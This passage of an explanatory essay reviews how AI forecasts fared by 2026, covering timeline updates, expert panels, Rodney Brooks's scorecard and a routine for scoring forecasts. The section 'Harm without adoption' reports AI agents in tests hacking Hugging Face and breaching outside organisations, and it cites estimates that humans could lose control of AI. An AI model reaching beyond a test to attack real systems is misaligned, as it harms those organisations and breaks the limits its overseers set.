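
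In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. This grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed badly. The largest error was now in the prediction about public concern. The project also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as the scenario had described for mid-2026, and judged that leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security.

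By November the authors thought they had been too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers from about 2030 to 2027.

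That is a large change to base on one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. AI research is unusually similar to such tests, so the finding should count in a forecast about AI research, but it is little evidence of how quickly other work will change.

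In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam finds that even at OpenAI and Google, AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds shorter time horizons on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's tests, but the difference is only a factor of two or three and doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

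Whether the gap is growing matters more than its present size. If time horizons double every four months, a constant threefold gap delays real work by only about six months, but a growing gap could delay it by years. Redwood's author also admits a mistake in the other direction. He expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but they now appear to be about 20 times as long, a log error of 1.6, which is larger than any in the AI Digest survey.

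### An expert panel and a sceptic's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began only in 2025, and many of its forecasts are for 2030 or later, so it has a short record. Its strength is that it puts the same questions to AI specialists, to superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and to the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists each question and its results, so outsiders can score the forecasts later.

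The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel answered a question from its first round again in 2026. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how much panellists changed their minds, but not whether they were right. The 2026 round also asked for near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, which outsiders can score much sooner than forecasts of AGI.

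The panel's first report also mislabelled one set of forecasts, which matters for scoring them. The institute had asked what share of panellists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but it presented the answers as the chances of those scenarios. A reader objected in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), comparing the forecasts to election polling. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, give or take 2 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 99%, not 55%. The institute corrected the wording.

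Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, has a longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic.

He also lists what he missed. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would grow out of research already published in 2018. Both parts came true, but he did not foresee that it would be large language models. Nor did he foresee how fast SpaceX would expand its use of the Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Sceptics are likely to make this kind of error about deployment. The rocket was already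 reliable and SpaceX was its own biggest customer, so growth did not have to wait for thousands of other firms to change how they worked.

Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if the event happens early. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is still right if the event happens in 2060. A good record on these predictions therefore shows that enthusiasts expected progress too soon, but not that Brooks's own timing was accurate. His predictions with a "by" date are a better test because they fail when progress is too slow. His newest predictions, for the decade to 2036, will be harder to grade. One is that robot hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and people may disagree about whether a clumsy but profitable robot hand counts as pathetic.

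### Harm without adoption

A forecast of economic benefit has to account for adoption, because one firm's gain hardly changes a national total. Accidents or misuse can cause harm without wide adoption, since a single system can do serious damage before anyone outside the company that built it has used it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a cybersecurity test. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a podcast episode recorded earlier that month, includes a note about the hack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. In all these cases, AI systems reached real computers outside the tests, though no customer had adopted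 them for that purpose.

For accidents like these, the number of attempts matters more than the share of firms using AI:

expected incidents = number of runs × chance of an incident per run

At a hypothetical rate of one incident per 10,000 runs, a company that does 20,000 test runs should expect two incidents and has about an 86% chance of at least one. This is true even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model, in which case an adoption survey would record no adoption.

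Even when only a few steps separate a model's capability from harm, all of them have to happen. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs access to it and enough skill to act on its answers, and the defences have to fail. Experts have misjudged these steps in both directions. They overestimated how many beginners would complete the laboratory tasks in the 2026 biology trial, but Epoch AI cites another study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI would help. The July incidents show that systems can cause harm outside a test, but not how often, because the companies didn't disclose how many similar runs ended safely.

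Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking personally, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Nobody can score that forecast because it gives no probability. Cotra gives a 0.5% chance that humans permanently lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. But the chance of no such loss is 99.5% if she is right and 95% if the true risk is ten times higher, so reaching the end of 2026 without one would barely help to tell which estimate is better. Forecasters of rare disasters learn more from near misses and from testing each step separately than from waiting for the outcome.

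### A scoring routine

A single analyst with a spreadsheet can use the following routine to check whether correcting for digital bias improves their forecasts.

1. **Record the digital forecast and the field forecast separately, before the results arrive.** Give each a median and a range. For the end of 2026, for example, Cotra forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and combined revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. If the index score is right and revenue is far off, the mistake lies in the step from one to the other. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses a similar mix of questions and adds one about uplift.
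2. **Fix the resolution rules.** Name the source, the date, the baseline and the definition, including whether revenue means a run rate or a full year's sales. Say what happens if the measure changes. OSWorld's developers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and OpenAI deleted the persuasion category from its risk ratings, which left AI Digest with a question it couldn't resolve.
3. **Keep the uncorrected forecast.** This is the number that the test score alone would have implied. Add a forecast of no change as well, since it would have beaten the survey's median on public concern.
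4. **Choose the scoring rule in advance.** Log error suits revenue and other quantities that can grow without limit, and the Brier score suits yes-or-no questions. A simple count of hits hides how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, but that record would mean one thing if the forecasts were bold and another if they were safe.
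5. **Score both versions on the same new cases.** Leave out any system that was used to estimate the correction.

The gains from correcting forecasts may be small. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a standard adjustment to the probabilities given by AI forecasting systems, which in one study improved the average Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, a reduction of about 6.5%. Detecting a gain that small requires scoring both the original and the adjusted forecasts.

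An average can also hide a correction that has stopped working. Suppose a firm forecasts what share of each new model's code its reviewers will accept. The uncorrected forecast is the model's test score, and the corrected forecast is 70% of that score.

| Model | Uncorrected forecast | Corrected forecast | Code accepted | Uncorrected error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 56% | 52% | 28 points | 4 points |
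| Second | 85% | 60% | 66% | 19 points | 6 points |
| Third | 88% | 62% | 79% | 9 points | 17 points |
| Fourth | 90% | 63% | 84% | 6 points | 21 points |

The correction is more accurate on average, with a typical error of 12 points compared with 15.5 for the raw score. But it did worse than the raw score on both of the latest models, because the code improved faster than the test scores did. The firm should re-estimate the correction before forecasting the fifth model.
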